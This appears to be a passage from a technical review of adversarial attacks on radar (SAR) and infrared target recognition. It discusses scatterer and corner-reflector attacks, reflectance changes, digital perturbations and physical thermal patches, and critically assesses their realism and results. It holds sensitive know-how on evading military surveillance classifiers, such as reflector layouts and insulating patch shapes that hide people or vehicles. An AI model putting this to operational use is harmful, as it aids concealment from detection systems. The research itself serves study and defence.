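Two smaller experiments, on 100 images with a shorter search, help explain why the scatterers work. The first raised the cap on a single scatterer's strength. At the original cap, the scatterer fooled the networks 45.6 percent of the time. The rate rose to 69.0 percent with the cap 0.5 decibels higher, which is about 6 percent in amplitude, and to 79.3 percent at 1.5 decibels higher. MSTAR images are usually rescaled so that the brightest pixel in each equals 1. A scatterer slightly brighter than the vehicle therefore dims the whole vehicle, and part of the attack's strength comes from this rescaling.

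In the second experiment, extended scatterers, such as edges and cylinders, averaged 57.5 percent, 35.1 points more than point-like ones. A corner reflector is point-like in this model, so SMGAA's headline rates are weak evidence of what one to three corner reflectors would achieve.

The way SMGAA combines the two images is also flawed. The researchers justify adding them by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but linearity holds for complex images, which include the phase, and the networks receive only magnitudes. If the vehicle contributes an amplitude of 1.0 to a pixel and the scatterer 0.5, the true result lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on their phases, but adding magnitudes always gives 1.5. The error hardly matters on dark ground, but it could change the image considerably on the bright parts of the vehicle.

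### Scatterers in the radar shadow

SMGAA starts its scatterers on the vehicle or in its shadow, because those two regions carry most of the information about the vehicle's shape. Starting them in the open background instead cut the fooling rate of a single scatterer from 45.6 to 20.9 percent. On AConvNet images, successful scatterers ended up mainly in the shadow, but also on the sides of the vehicle.

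Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, raise three objections to placing reflecting objects on the ground around a vehicle. An object in the vehicle's radar shadow would return almost no echo, the shadow moves when the radar looks from another side, and the objects stay behind when the vehicle drives off. SMGAA's published averages do not separate scatterers on the vehicle from those in shadow, so readers cannot tell how many of the successful attacks are physically impossible.

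Their On-Target Scatterer Attack keeps the same scattering model and adds a reward for staying on the vehicle:

maximise L(f(x + I(Θ)), y) + (λ/N) · Σᵢ S(xᵢ, yᵢ).

N is the number of scatterers and λ sets the weight of the reward. The score S is the sum of narrow bell curves centred on each pixel of the vehicle, capped so that it is constant across the vehicle. Its gradient there is zero, so the search only maximises the loss. If a scatterer moves off the vehicle, the score falls and its gradient pulls the scatterer back.

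Ye and colleagues simulated the attack on 100 MSTAR images against eight convolutional networks and one graph neural network. They found much higher success rates than SMGAA's under the same restriction, but part of the gap comes from how they applied that restriction. They let SMGAA search without it and then deleted any scatterers that had landed off the vehicle, which could leave SMGAA with fewer scatterers or none. SMGAA would have been a stronger baseline if its search had been confined to the vehicle from the start. The experiment still shows that the shadow is not essential to this kind of attack.

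It does not solve the larger problem that an attacker would have to know where the radar will be and rearrange the objects before each pass. Both methods compute a new set of scatterers for every image, and every image shows the vehicle from a different direction.

### Changing how the vehicle reflects

*SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) calls scatterer attacks of this kind "pseudo physics" because they start from a single fixed image. Its own method alters a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle by changing how strongly each of the model's thousands of small surfaces reflects, without adding any objects. RaySAR, an open-source simulator, then traces rays from the radar to the model and back to produce the image.

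Each surface has one coefficient for mirror-like reflection and one for diffuse scattering. The attack blends both with the values of the surrounding ground:

F′ = [1 − (a + δ)] · F_vehicle + (a + δ) · F_ground.

Here a is a random number between 0 and 1 for each surface, and δ is the change that the attacker optimises. The closer a + δ comes to 1, the more the surface reflects like the ground, so the vehicle tends to fade into its surroundings. RaySAR has no usable gradient, so the researchers estimate one by changing the coefficients slightly, running the simulator again and dividing the change in loss by the size of the step. They do this for batches of surfaces because treating each surface separately would take far too long.

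They trained the classifiers on simulated images too, and the classifiers reached 100 percent accuracy before the attack. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, a ResNet50, on simulated views taken every 10 degrees around each vehicle.

| Vehicle | Accuracy after random changes to the coefficients (%) | Accuracy after optimised changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 88.89 | 2.78 |
| BRDM-2 | 100 | 0 |
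| BTR-60 | 100 | 100 |
| T-72 | 100 | 16.67 |
| ZIL-131 | 100 | 13.89 |
| ZSU-23-4 | 100 | 80.56 |

The attack failed completely on the BTR-60. The researchers suggest this is because the armoured carrier's outline and texture are unlike those of the other vehicles. The network may instead label any faint vehicle a BTR-60, in which case dimming a real one could never cause an error. The universal perturbations of 2022 mostly failed on the T-72 for a similar reason. Counting the wrong labels would show which explanation is correct.

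Results for the T-72 also varied with the network and the viewing angle. The attack succeeded every time against DenseNet121 but only 16.67 percent of the time against a vision transformer. When the researchers kept the optimised coefficients and simulated views at every degree, the success rate across ten networks averaged 84.17 percent in the best 60-degree sector and 48.00 percent in the worst. The attack improves on SMGAA by covering many directions with one set of changes, whereas SMGAA needs a new set for each image.

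In other ways, however, this work is further from real radar. SMGAA adds calculated echoes to measured images, whereas here the vehicle, the ground and the training data all come from one simulator. RaySAR approximates radar reflection with shading formulas from optics, and it needs data on material properties, which Lemeire and colleagues note are scarce. The optimisation also assigns reflection coefficients without checking whether any material has them. Even if such materials exist, an attacker would have to cover the vehicle with a patchwork of them.

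Some proposed attacks use switchable metasurfaces, thin engineered sheets whose effect on reflected waves can be changed electronically while the radar is collecting data. Lemeire and colleagues describe two simulated attacks of this type. SAR-PeGA (2023) searches for a switching sequence whose effect on the image comes closest to a universal perturbation computed beforehand. MIGAA (2024) switches the phase of the reflected waves in a regular rhythm. Both methods process the altered echoes into an image with a standard focusing algorithm. The sheet transmits no signal of its own, but it has to respond to the radar's signal as it arrives, and the technology is still immature.

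### Reflectors for an unknown viewing direction

Lemeire and colleagues first posted SAIPAS in November 2025. The attacker places ordinary corner reflectors on the vehicle and the ground around it without knowing the radar's viewing direction. Earlier reflector attacks assumed that the attacker knew this direction and that the reflectors faced the radar perfectly.

A corner reflector returns a strong echo over about 90 degrees of compass direction, so four of them facing different directions can cover the full circle. The attacker chooses each reflector's position and tilt, and one rotation shared by the whole set, which makes 13 parameters for four reflectors.

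Let S be the scene, R(Θ) the reflectors, and O the operation that turns a scene into a radar image from incidence angle θ and compass direction φ. The method rests on the approximation

O(S + R(Θ), θ, φ) ≈ O(S, θ, φ) + O(R(Θ), θ, φ).

The first term on the right already exists as an MSTAR image, so only the reflectors need simulating. The approximation ignores waves that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle, and assumes that neither blocks the other from the radar.

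Ideally the classifier would be wrong from every direction. Since no search can check infinitely many directions, the attack uses a sample of N views and maximises the average loss over them:

maximise (1/N) · Σₙ L(f(O(S, θₙ, φₙ) + O(R(Θ), θₙ, φₙ)), y).

By default the sample has one view every 10 degrees, and the researchers test the result on the remaining images of the same vehicle. An average can be high even if the attack always fails from some directions, so this objective doesn't guarantee protection from all sides.

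The simulated radar follows the steps of a real one, starting with a chirp. The strength of each reflector's echo depends on the angle. To calculate this strength, the researchers add up the echoes from fifteen possible paths over the three plates: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. For each path, they work out which part of the last plate the wave illuminates and how strongly that part radiates back. Earlier measurements of real reflectors agreed closely with this method. The simulation then keeps one polarisation, removes the carrier frequency, and focuses the signal into an image with the standard range-Doppler algorithm. SMGAA leaves out most of these steps, and its scatterers do not have to match any object that could be built.

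Vehicles in the MSTAR images are only roughly centred, so a reflector fixed to a certain pixel would shift relative to the vehicle from one image to the next. The researchers rotate all the images of a vehicle to a common heading, average them to find its outline, and fit that outline to each image so that the reflectors stay in the same place relative to the vehicle.

A genetic algorithm searches by maintaining a population of 40 arrangements and combining and mutating the better ones over 60 rounds. Three other search methods did clearly worse with the same number of evaluations. None of the four needs the network's gradient. The researchers describe the main experiment as white-box, but an attacker would only need a working copy of the classifier that reports its confidence in each label and can be run thousands of times.

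Without an attack, AConvNet classified 99.6 percent of its test images correctly. The table gives its fooling rates with reflectors, averaged over the ten vehicle types.

| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing direction | Fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four, placed at random | None | 7.4 |
| Three, optimised | None | 40.7 |
| Four, optimised | None | 69.1 |
| Eight, optimised | None | 82.2 |
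| One, optimised | Within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| One, optimised | Exact | 99.2 |

The random arrangement is a useful control because its four reflectors also covered the full circle. Bright objects near a vehicle therefore do not often confuse AConvNet by themselves, and their positions matter a great deal.

With three reflectors, about a quarter of the circle has no reflector facing it. This gap alone would lower the rate from 69.1 to roughly 52 percent, and the actual rate is even lower. With eight, at least two are visible from any direction, but they take more work to set up on and around a vehicle and are easier to notice.

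The last row of the table matches the earlier studies' assumption and also uses the same image to optimise and test the attack. The fall from 99.2 to 47.3 percent shows how much a reflector attack can depend on knowing the radar's position. Lemeire and colleagues decline to compare their rates with those of earlier attacks, because each study models the objects differently and a method can reach very high rates by giving up realism.

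Their transfer results are mixed. Reflectors optimised for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Reflectors optimised for the other substitute networks were less effective against different networks, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool whichever substitute was used. All five networks were trained on MSTAR, so these tests cover an attacker who has similar training data but doesn't know the victim's design. An attacker without such data would probably do worse, as the digital experiments with simulated images suggest.

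### What the SAIPAS figures assume

The attacker in SAIPAS knows the radar's technical specifications. The researchers took the frequency, bandwidth, distance and polarisation from the MSTAR records and estimated the rest from similar systems. They used the same simulated radar to optimise the reflectors and to test them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much less effective the attack would be if the attacker estimated the bandwidth wrongly or the radar used another polarisation. It also assumes that every reflector stands exactly at its calculated position.

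The reflectors' brightness is also partly a choice. MSTAR images have an arbitrary scale, so the researchers set the reflector's head-on echo to half the average peak brightness of the vehicles. This is cautious compared with SMGAA's level, but nobody has checked whether a real reflector of the modelled size would be that bright. The SMGAA experiments suggest that brightness strongly affects the result.

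Lemeire and colleagues criticise SMGAA for placing scatterers in shadow, but their own simulation also ignores shadowing of reflectors. A simulated reflector still returns a signal when the vehicle stands between it and the radar. They acknowledge that this may exaggerate the range of directions from which the reflectors work. The problem could be serious for reflectors close to a tank, which is tall enough to hide them from a radar low on the horizon.

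Most of the MSTAR images show the vehicles from such low angles, and seven of the ten vehicles appear only at those angles. For those seven, "unknown direction" therefore means only an unknown compass direction. The evidence that one arrangement works at different heights comes from the other three vehicles, the 2S1, the BRDM-2 and the ZSU-23-4.

The evaluation also includes images on which the classifier had trained. The researchers used 70 percent of MSTAR for training, then drew the attack's views from the whole set to get closely spaced directions. It is hard to tell which way this biases the result. The classifier is more confident about images it has learned, which would make the attack harder, but the reflectors and the classifier are also both fitted to the same vehicle on the same patch of ground, which may make it easier. A real attacker would need radar images of its own vehicle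 from many sides, or a good simulation of them. With views 90 degrees apart instead of 10, the fooling rate fell to 37.0 percent.

Seeing the vehicle from several directions also helps an observer. A fooling rate of 69.1 percent means that AConvNet still names the vehicle correctly in about three of ten views. If errors in different views were independent, three views would all be wrong only a third of the time. Errors from neighbouring directions are surely related, so the real benefit would be smaller, but a radar that returned from another side could expose the attack. Lemeire and colleagues also note that someone would have to realign the reflectors if the vehicle shifted relative to its background, and that reflectors at the computed positions might block its moving parts or optical sensors.

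The simulations also leave out any response by the defender. AConvNet was never trained on images with reflectors, although *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* had already shown that training on simulated scatterers makes a network more resistant to them.

Finally, the experiment tests only classifiers on cropped images. In a surveillance system, bright reflectors might well help a detector find the vehicle, so an attacker who wants to hide has more use for a weaker echo. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, propose a patch that works by attenuation. They report that it degrades radar detectors, is hard to notice and transfers to other models. They also object that earlier attacks on such detectors ignored the constraints of a physical attack.

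### No published test with a real radar

In an October 2026 revision, Lemeire and colleagues state that the literature contains no validated end-to-end flight test of an adversarial attack on SAR recognition, and that every evaluation relies on simulation. Preprints up to early October 2026 do not appear to include such a test either. Armed forces may have run unpublished tests.

Reflectors are routinely used for radar calibration, so they are unlikely to be the obstacle to a real-world test. A convincing test would also need a vehicle, an imaging radar that passes it from several sides, and a classifier that reliably recognises the vehicle in that radar's images before anyone adds a reflector. It would have to include randomly placed reflectors to distinguish a computed attack from ordinary clutter. The SMGAA researchers listed real-world validation as future work in 2022.

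## Experiments on digital infrared images, from vehicles to distant point targets

Digital attacks on infrared images work much like those on stored radar images. Published experiments range from vehicles a kilometre or more away to targets so distant that they fill only a few pixels. The evidence is much stronger for vehicles, although the distant targets more closely resemble what a missile-warning sensor detects.

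### Vehicles at long range

In an early experiment, reported in *Deep adversarial attack on target detection systems*, Osahor and Nasrabadi (2021) used the Comanche dataset, which contains thermal images of ten targets, each seen from 72 directions five degrees apart. They trained a VGG16 network on more than 13,800 small images of targets and over 5,000 of background clutter, and it distinguished the two with over 99 percent accuracy. To search a whole frame, the detector slides a window of 40 by 74 pixels across it and classifies each position, producing a heat map of likely targets.

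The attack was a version of FGSM that pushes the network towards a chosen wrong answer. It altered only the window around each target. Performance fell by more than 40 percent, and the heat map in their example no longer marked the targets, although the researchers say an expert could still recognise them.

The paper does not report how large a change caused this fall, or whether the 40 percent means percentage points. It tested limits on the change from almost zero up to 1, which is the entire brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do. Changes near the top of that range would be obvious to anyone. The paper also describes no test with human experts and no comparison with random noise, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

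A later study with better controls, *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, 2024), used mid-wave infrared video of seven military vehicles, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each vehicle drove in a circle at distances of 1,000 to 4,500 m from the camera. The researchers trained YOLOv3, a widely used detector, to find the vehicles. They then used full knowledge of the detector to compute one universal pattern that makes it report nothing. The pattern could change each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255.

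They computed the pattern from daytime video at 1,500 m only and tested it at the other distances. The table gives mean average precision (mAP) on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Distance (m) | mAP without attack | mAP with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 2,500 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 3,500 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

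The average reduction was 88.6 percent. The median of these seven results is about 90 percent, although the abstract gives a median above 95. Random noise with the same limit lowered the score by less than 1 percent on average, and the pattern with its pixels shuffled lowered it by only 16 percent, so the effect depends mostly on how the pixels are arranged. A pattern computed from two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the SUV, cut the average score on the other seven from 0.62 to 0.02, so the attacker needs few examples.

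An attack can lower mAP without hiding vehicles. In a preliminary test with weaker patterns, a limit of 4 grey levels lowered the score from 0.59 to 0.39, but the detector still found 72 percent of the vehicles, about as many as without an attack. With a limit of 6 it found 37 percent, and with a limit of 8 only 4 percent. An attacker who wants to hide vehicles needs the stronger pattern, and van Lier and colleagues concede that a trained operator might notice even that one.

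The pattern transfers poorly to other cameras and times of day. When the researchers applied the daytime infrared pattern to night-time infrared video, the score fell by 39 percent, compared with up to 97 percent under the original conditions. Across all transfers between daytime infrared, night-time infrared and visible light, the reduction ranged from 2 to 42 percent. Each kind of video had its own trained detector, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the network and how much from the images. Either way, an attacker would need to know a good deal about the system and have access to the camera or its data stream to insert the pattern.

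*An Optimized Global Disturbance Adversarial Attack Method for Infrared Object Detection* (Dai and Jiang, 2023) also presents a whole-image attack, but against Faster R-CNN rather than YOLOv3. Faster R-CNN first picks out promising regions and then classifies them.

### Models that describe infrared images in words

Some newer systems, called vision-language models, can caption an image or answer questions about it. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *InfraPatch*, attacked ten of these models after adapting them to infrared-style images. Their attack replaces a square covering about 5 percent of the image with grey values. It tries up to five positions for the square and uses gradients to adjust the grey values, aiming to make the model report a giraffe. The researchers counted only images in which the model had not reported a giraffe before the attack.

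| Task | Models tested | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object in the image | 4 | 91.33 to 100 |
| Writing a caption or short answer | 4 | 86.00 to 96.33 |
| Answering yes or no to "Is there a giraffe in the image?" | 2 | 100 |

Grey squares of the same size but without computed values never made any of the three models tested this way output "giraffe", so covering part of the picture is not enough. Hu and colleagues also adapted three older infrared attacks designed to hide pedestrians, which succeeded only 1.33 to 14.69 percent of the time. That comparison favours the new method, because the older ones search without gradients and had different computing budgets.

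The high success rates were measured under easy conditions for the attacker, who knows the model fully and computes a new patch for every image. The researchers used software to turn 300 everyday photographs into infrared-style images, rather than taking pictures with a thermal camera. The four models that name objects got only 132 to 180 of these images right before the attack, so they were not strong recognisers. In every task the attack is designed to make the model report an object that isn't there. The experiment did not test how easily a patch could make such a model overlook a real vehicle, and Hu and colleagues do not claim that a physical patch would work.

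### Why a distant target is a different problem

A patch covering 5 percent of the picture would be much larger than a distant target. *Exploiting Gaussian Agnostic Representation Learning with Diffusion Priors* (2025) reports that, in two standard datasets, more than 90 percent of targets cover less than 0.15 percent of the image. That is fewer than 100 pixels in a 256-by-256 image. Such targets have almost no shape or texture, so the software has to find them by their contrast with the surroundings. This technique is called infrared small-target detection, and *RDANet* (2026) lists aerial early warning among its uses.

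Researchers measure the contrast with the signal-to-clutter ratio, usually defined as

SCR = |μₜ − μ_b| / σ_b,

where μₜ is the average brightness of the target, μ_b that of the background around it, and σ_b the standard deviation of the background. The average ratio is 6.24 in one of the two datasets and 1.83 in the other. If the brightness of the clutter followed a bell curve, about 3 percent of background pixels would be at least as bright as a target with a ratio of 1.83. That is roughly 2,200 pixels in a 256 by 256 image. The edges of clouds and the glint of the sea make matters worse because they form bright clusters that look like targets.

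An attacker who may change only a point target has very few pixels to work with. FGSM is powerful because it adds up small effects across many pixels. The window that Osahor and Nasrabadi altered holds 2,960 pixels, whereas a target 3 pixels wide and 3 high has nine. The attacker could still erase a target that is only 8 grey levels brighter than its surroundings by darkening it by 8 levels. But this would delete the data rather than exploit a weakness in the network, since no person or other program could find the target either. An attacker who controls the whole frame has many more options, such as changing the nearby clutter or adding false bright dots.

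Physical patches would be even harder to use on distant targets. The patches in *Adversarial Infrared Geometry* (2024) fooled a pedestrian detector at 2 to 6 metres, where a person fills much of the view. On a target of only a few pixels, the camera would blur any pattern into a single change in brightness.

Intersection over union (IoU), the usual score for small-target detectors, needs careful interpretation because it can be low even when the detector finds the target. It divides the number of pixels shared by the true target and the area the detector marks by the number of pixels in either. If the detector marks a 3 by 3 pixel target one column too far to the left, the two areas share 6 of 12 pixels, and IoU falls to 50 percent. Researchers therefore often also report the share of targets found and the false-alarm rate, which matter more for a warning system.

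### Training against the most harmful noise and blur

Small-target detectors can fail without any attacker. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Infrared Small Target Detection Robustness with Bi-Level Adversarial Framework*, examined how noise, blur and image processing affect them, and trained detectors to cope. One network, S, chooses a corruption for each image, and the detector, D, learns to find the target despite it. If ω stands for the detector's weights and θ for those of the network that chooses, training has two nested objectives:

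minimise over ω: L(D(x; ω), y) + λ · L(D(x̂; ω), y),

where x̂ = S(x; θ*), and θ* solves

maximise over θ: L(D(S(x; θ); ω), y).

Here x is the clean image, x̂ the corrupted one, and y the true outline of the target. The inner problem finds the corruption that most degrades the current detector. The outer problem then improves the detector on both versions, weighted equally because the researchers set λ to 1. As the detector learns to withstand mild corruptions, the other network has to find worse ones.

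Liu and colleagues train the choosing network with reinforcement learning, because the choice between, say, blur and noise has no gradient to follow. The network assigns each corruption a probability, receives the detector's loss as its reward, and raises the probability of the corruptions that produced the highest loss. They update the network and the detector alternately in small steps, because solving the inner problem completely before every adjustment of the detector would take too long.

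The table shows the effect on DNANet, an established small-target detector that scores 76.61 percent on clean images from the same dataset.

| Corruption | IoU after ordinary training (%) | IoU after bi-level training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 2.81 | 17.40 |
| Shot noise | 2.66 | 17.51 |
| Defocus blur | 24.93 | 32.50 |
| Motion blur | 27.00 | 29.56 |
| Gaussian blur | 33.78 | 43.15 |
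| Changed brightness | 58.91 | 61.67 |
| Changed contrast | 30.40 | 45.76 |
| Pixelation | 57.58 | 62.38 |
| JPEG compression | 61.88 | 63.10 |

Noise almost completely disables the ordinary detector, and even the retrained one keeps less than a quarter of its score on clean images. Blur is less harmful, and compression has little effect.

The paper reports its headline gains in relative terms, which makes them look larger. The 21.96 percent gain on corrupted images is for another detector, ACM, whose IoU rose by 6.56 percentage points, from 29.87 to 36.43 percent. Training ACM on noise alone raised its IoU to 36.17 percent, so the learned search for the worst corruption added only about a quarter of a point.

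On clean images from IRSTD-1K, a harder dataset, the researchers claim a relative gain in IoU of 4.97 percent over DNANet, from 64.33 to 67.53 percent. Their model combines the new training with a redesigned network. It found the same share of targets as DNANet, 89.56 percent, but its false-alarm rate was 80 percent higher. An unmodified DNANet given the new training reached an IoU of only 65.28 percent, but it produced 39 percent fewer false alarms than it did without that training and found almost as many targets. This version would probably be more useful in a warning system, despite its smaller gain in IoU.

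None of these tests involves an attacker. The network that selects the faults is limited to ordinary ones such as noise and blur, whereas an attacker computes a separate change for every pixel. A detector that tolerates noise may therefore still fail against a much smaller computed change. The field's terminology can obscure this difference. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026), for example, counts adversarial attacks among "various corruptions".

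This fragility also makes attacks harder to study. Random noise had no effect on the vehicle detector of van Lier and colleagues, so the harm from their pattern came from its design. With small targets, strong noise alone can ruin the result, so an experimenter has to show that a computed change does more damage than random noise of the same size. *Rethinking Generalizable Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) also describes these detectors as highly sensitive to differences between sensors, so a change of camera can cause errors too.

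### Direct attacks on small-target detectors

*Adversarial Defense Technology for Small Infrared Targets*, by Yu, Xue and colleagues (2024), does attack such detectors directly, mainly to produce training material for a defence. They compute the change to the image on ResNet-18, an ordinary image classifier, and apply it to four small-target detectors, including DNANet. The attack compares the clean and altered images at four depths inside the classifier. It makes their internal features as different as possible at the first three depths, and makes one to three random areas of background resemble the target at the deepest.

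Their example shows both kinds of error. Inside the detector, the features of the real target almost vanish and new target-like features appear elsewhere. They also note that standard attacks often leave isolated bright points that resemble targets. In a warning system, such points could cause false alarms even if the real target remained visible.

Yu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 grey levels out of 255 because much smaller changes had no significant effect and much larger ones were easy to see. They also trained a filter meant to remove the attacker's changes before the image reaches the detector. Against the attacks they tested, the filter kept each detector's score at 75 percent or more of the original, and it lowered the score on clean images by at most 7 percent. They used a fifth of the dataset's 1,367 images for testing, and the attacks altered stored images one at a time.

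Researchers disagree about how vulnerable small targets are. Yu and colleagues argue that most attacks work well on small targets because these have so few pixels and so little contrast. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Object Detection Adversarial Attack for Infrared Imagery in Remote Sensing*, start from the opposite observation, that existing attacks perform poorly on small targets and place much of their perturbation on irrelevant parts of the image. The size of the permitted perturbation may explain part of the disagreement, but settling it would require testing the same attacks on large and small targets within the same limit.

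Many systems also use multiple frames, because a distant target is easier to find if it moves steadily against the background. However, *MI-DETR* (2026) points out that the background can move too, so signs of motion do not always come from the target. According to *Beyond Motion Cues and Structural Sparsity* (2025), many multi-frame detectors depend so heavily on motion, and on targets being few and small, that they are less robust.

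An attack on such a system would have to work across multiple frames. A fixed pattern like the one van Lier and colleagues used would largely cancel out in software that subtracts one frame from the next. They say that it would not work on moving-object detectors that don't use deep learning, and that its effect on networks that combine frames to find small objects is unknown. An attacker would probably need a dot that moves plausibly from frame to frame to create a false target, and could hide a real one only by suppressing it long enough for the tracker to lose it.

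Preprints from 2025 and 2026 do not appear to include an attack on a small-target detector, or on a tracker that follows such targets across frames. In the survey *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (October 2026), the heading "Adversarial Networks" covers networks that learn by competing with each other and a training method that simulates degraded images. Published attacks on infrared images mostly concern vehicles and pedestrians. For the targets that most resemble a distant missile, the public evidence consists largely of one study on single frames, though unpublished or obscure work may exist.

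## Physical tests against thermal cameras

An attacker who can't access the stored infrared image can still change the heat that reaches the camera. Several groups have tried this with real cameras and people, so the evidence is more realistic than the simulations available for radar. But in most of these trials, the person stood less than 10 m from the camera.

Researchers usually try to make the detector miss a person. A detector reports only the boxes whose confidence, from 0 to 1, exceeds a threshold the operator can set. Researchers generally count an attempt as a success when the confidence for a person falls below that threshold, and they call the share of successes the attack success rate.

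### From light bulbs to insulating patches

In 2021, Zhu and others published an attack in which a person held up a board of small lit bulbs, which a thermal camera shows as bright spots. They used the detector's gradients to choose where the spots should go. The bulbs need power and are easy to see. Wei and colleagues also object that an extra heat source doesn't suit someone who needs to hide heat from a thermal detector.

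In 2022, Zhu and others turned to insulation, which blocks body heat and looks dark to the camera. Their clothing carried a pattern resembling a QR code around the whole body, so that it could work from several angles. Wei and colleagues then reduced the attack to a patch of insulating material with a computed shape and position. Let M be a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the person and 0 elsewhere, and let x̂ be the nearly uniform grey of the material. The camera then records

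x′ = x · (1 − M) + x̂ · M,

and the attack solves

minimise over M: maxᵢ sᵢ(x′) + λ₁ · B(M) + λ₂ · A(M).

Here sᵢ is the detector's confidence in box i, so the attack lowers the confidence of the strongest detection. B penalises large patches and partly covered pixels. A discourages scattered patterns by rewarding covered pixels whose neighbours are also covered. Without these two terms, the attack succeeded on every stored image but produced a pattern too scattered to make easily. With them, it succeeded 93.6 percent of the time. Ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles, placed at the computed position, succeeded 54.16 percent of the time. The computed shape succeeded 59.68 percent of the time at random positions, so shape and position matter about equally.

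Wei and colleagues compared all three methods in simulation, using stored images of pedestrians that the detector had found with high confidence. Average precision fell from 100 percent to 35.88 percent with the bulbs, 12.30 percent with the full suit of clothing and 12.05 percent with the single patch.

They then filmed a person wearing the patch. With the camera indoors, 4 m away and directly in front, the wearer escaped detection in 94.67 percent of frames. The rate fell to 83.38 percent when the camera moved 30 degrees to the side and to 76.70 percent when the person sat down. Outdoors it was 87.70 percent. Moving the camera from 4 to 6 m lowered the rate by 17 points, to 77.25 percent, although Wei and colleagues consider the effect of such changes relatively small. Each figure comes from about 200 frames shot in 20 seconds, and because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, the effective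 sample is much smaller than 200.

### Searching with simple shapes

The attacks described so far use the detector's gradients, so they are white-box. *Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a black-box alternative called AdvIB. The attacker attaches a few hot and cold blocks inside the clothing, where they appear as light and dark rectangles in the thermal image. A few numbers describe each block's position, length, angle and shade.

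AdvIB finds these numbers by differential evolution, a search that keeps a population of candidate arrangements. It forms a new candidate from three others,

θ_new = θ₁ + R · (θ₂ − θ₃),

mixes it with an existing one, and keeps whichever gives the lower confidence. R sets the size of the step. Like the search for reflectors in SAIPAS, it needs no gradients, only a working detector that reports its confidence. Against YOLOv3 it took an average of 473 queries per image. Nobody could do this with a sensor in the field, so a real attacker would have to search on a substitute and hope that the result transfers.

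The search succeeded 49.2 percent of the time on stored images, compared with 44.6 percent for the same number of equally sized blocks placed at random. Most of the effect therefore came from covering part of a warm body, and the optimisation added less than five percentage points.

The camera trial gave much higher figures. Hu and colleagues tested AdvIB at four distances between 3.8 and 8.6 m and seven angles from front to back. The success rate was 100 percent at every angle at the shortest distance and above 80 percent in 21 of the 28 combinations, but it fell as low as 40.8 percent at 5.4 m. They published a comparison with randomly placed blocks only for digital tests, so it is unclear how much of the physical success came from the search.

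*Adversarial Infrared Geometry* uses lines, triangles and ellipses, in a method called AdvIG. Its search, particle swarm optimisation, moves a group of candidates through the possible shapes. Each candidate θ has a velocity v, which changes at every round:

v ← ωv + a(p − θ) + b(g − θ).

The first term keeps the candidate moving in its current direction. The other terms pull it towards p, its own best shape so far, and g, the best shape so far among all candidates.

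Ellipses fooled YOLOv3 on every stored image after an average of 2.6 queries. The search starts from random shapes, so one of the first few ellipses usually worked. This suggests that covering enough of the body is sufficient to fool the detector, with little need for a carefully computed pattern. Against DETR, a transformer-based detector, ellipses succeeded only 58.6 percent of the time and needed 219 queries.

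With a real camera at 2 to 6 m, ellipses succeeded 96.2 percent of the time on average, triangles 61.2 percent and lines 61.1 percent. Combining shapes did not help. Ellipses worked best at 2 and 3 m, whereas the success rate for triangles rose from 45.8 percent at 2 m to 88.9 percent at 6 m.

### Surviving changes of pose and distance

A pattern computed for one image may fail as soon as the person turns or steps back. Most of these methods guard against this with expectation over transformation (EOT), a technique that Athalye and others introduced in 2018. The attacker simulates many ways in which the image could change and looks for the pattern that works best on average:

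minimise over θ: (1/L) · Σₗ s(tₗ(x′(θ))).

Here θ describes the pattern, x′(θ) is the image with the pattern added, and s is the detector's confidence score for the person. The terms t₁ to t_L are randomly chosen transformations, such as shifting, resizing, blur or sensor noise.

Suppose pattern A lowers the confidence to 0.1 in the original image but leaves it at 0.9 in four shifted versions, while pattern B lowers it to 0.35 in all five. An attacker who looks only at the original image would choose A. An attacker using EOT would average over all five images, getting 0.74 for A and 0.35 for B, and choose B, which stays below a threshold of 0.5 in every image. Lemeire and colleagues average over viewing directions for the same reason when they place radar reflectors.

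EOT protects only against changes that resemble the simulated ones. In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore add a transformation that imitates clothing folds and body movement. It bends the pattern with a thin-plate spline, the smooth warping formula that SRAW also applies to radar images. They don't report any comparison without this step, so its contribution is unclear.

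### One pattern for every wearer

That 2026 method, the Universal Physical Patch Attack (UPPA), averages over people as well as transformations. It searches for one layout of cold patches that works on anyone, whereas AdvIB and AdvIG compute a new arrangement for every image. The patches form a grid of blocks with curved edges, and particle swarm optimization determines the curves and which blocks to leave out.

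Hu and colleagues tested UPPA digitally on nine detectors and five sets of thermal images. The average success rate per dataset ranged from 52.59 to 77.90 percent, but results differed greatly between detectors. On FLIR, a widely used set of street images, the attack fooled Faster R-CNN 89.91 percent of the time but DETR only 20.20 percent. The researchers computed a separate pattern for each of the 45 pairs of detector and dataset, so the pattern was less universal than the name suggests.

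In a stricter test, the pattern was computed on FLIR images and applied unchanged to the other four sets. The success rate against YOLOv3 was 62.42 percent on FLIR and between 34.27 and 77.01 percent on the other four. The paper gives an average transfer rate of 51.75 percent, but that includes FLIR itself, and the average without it is 49.08 percent.

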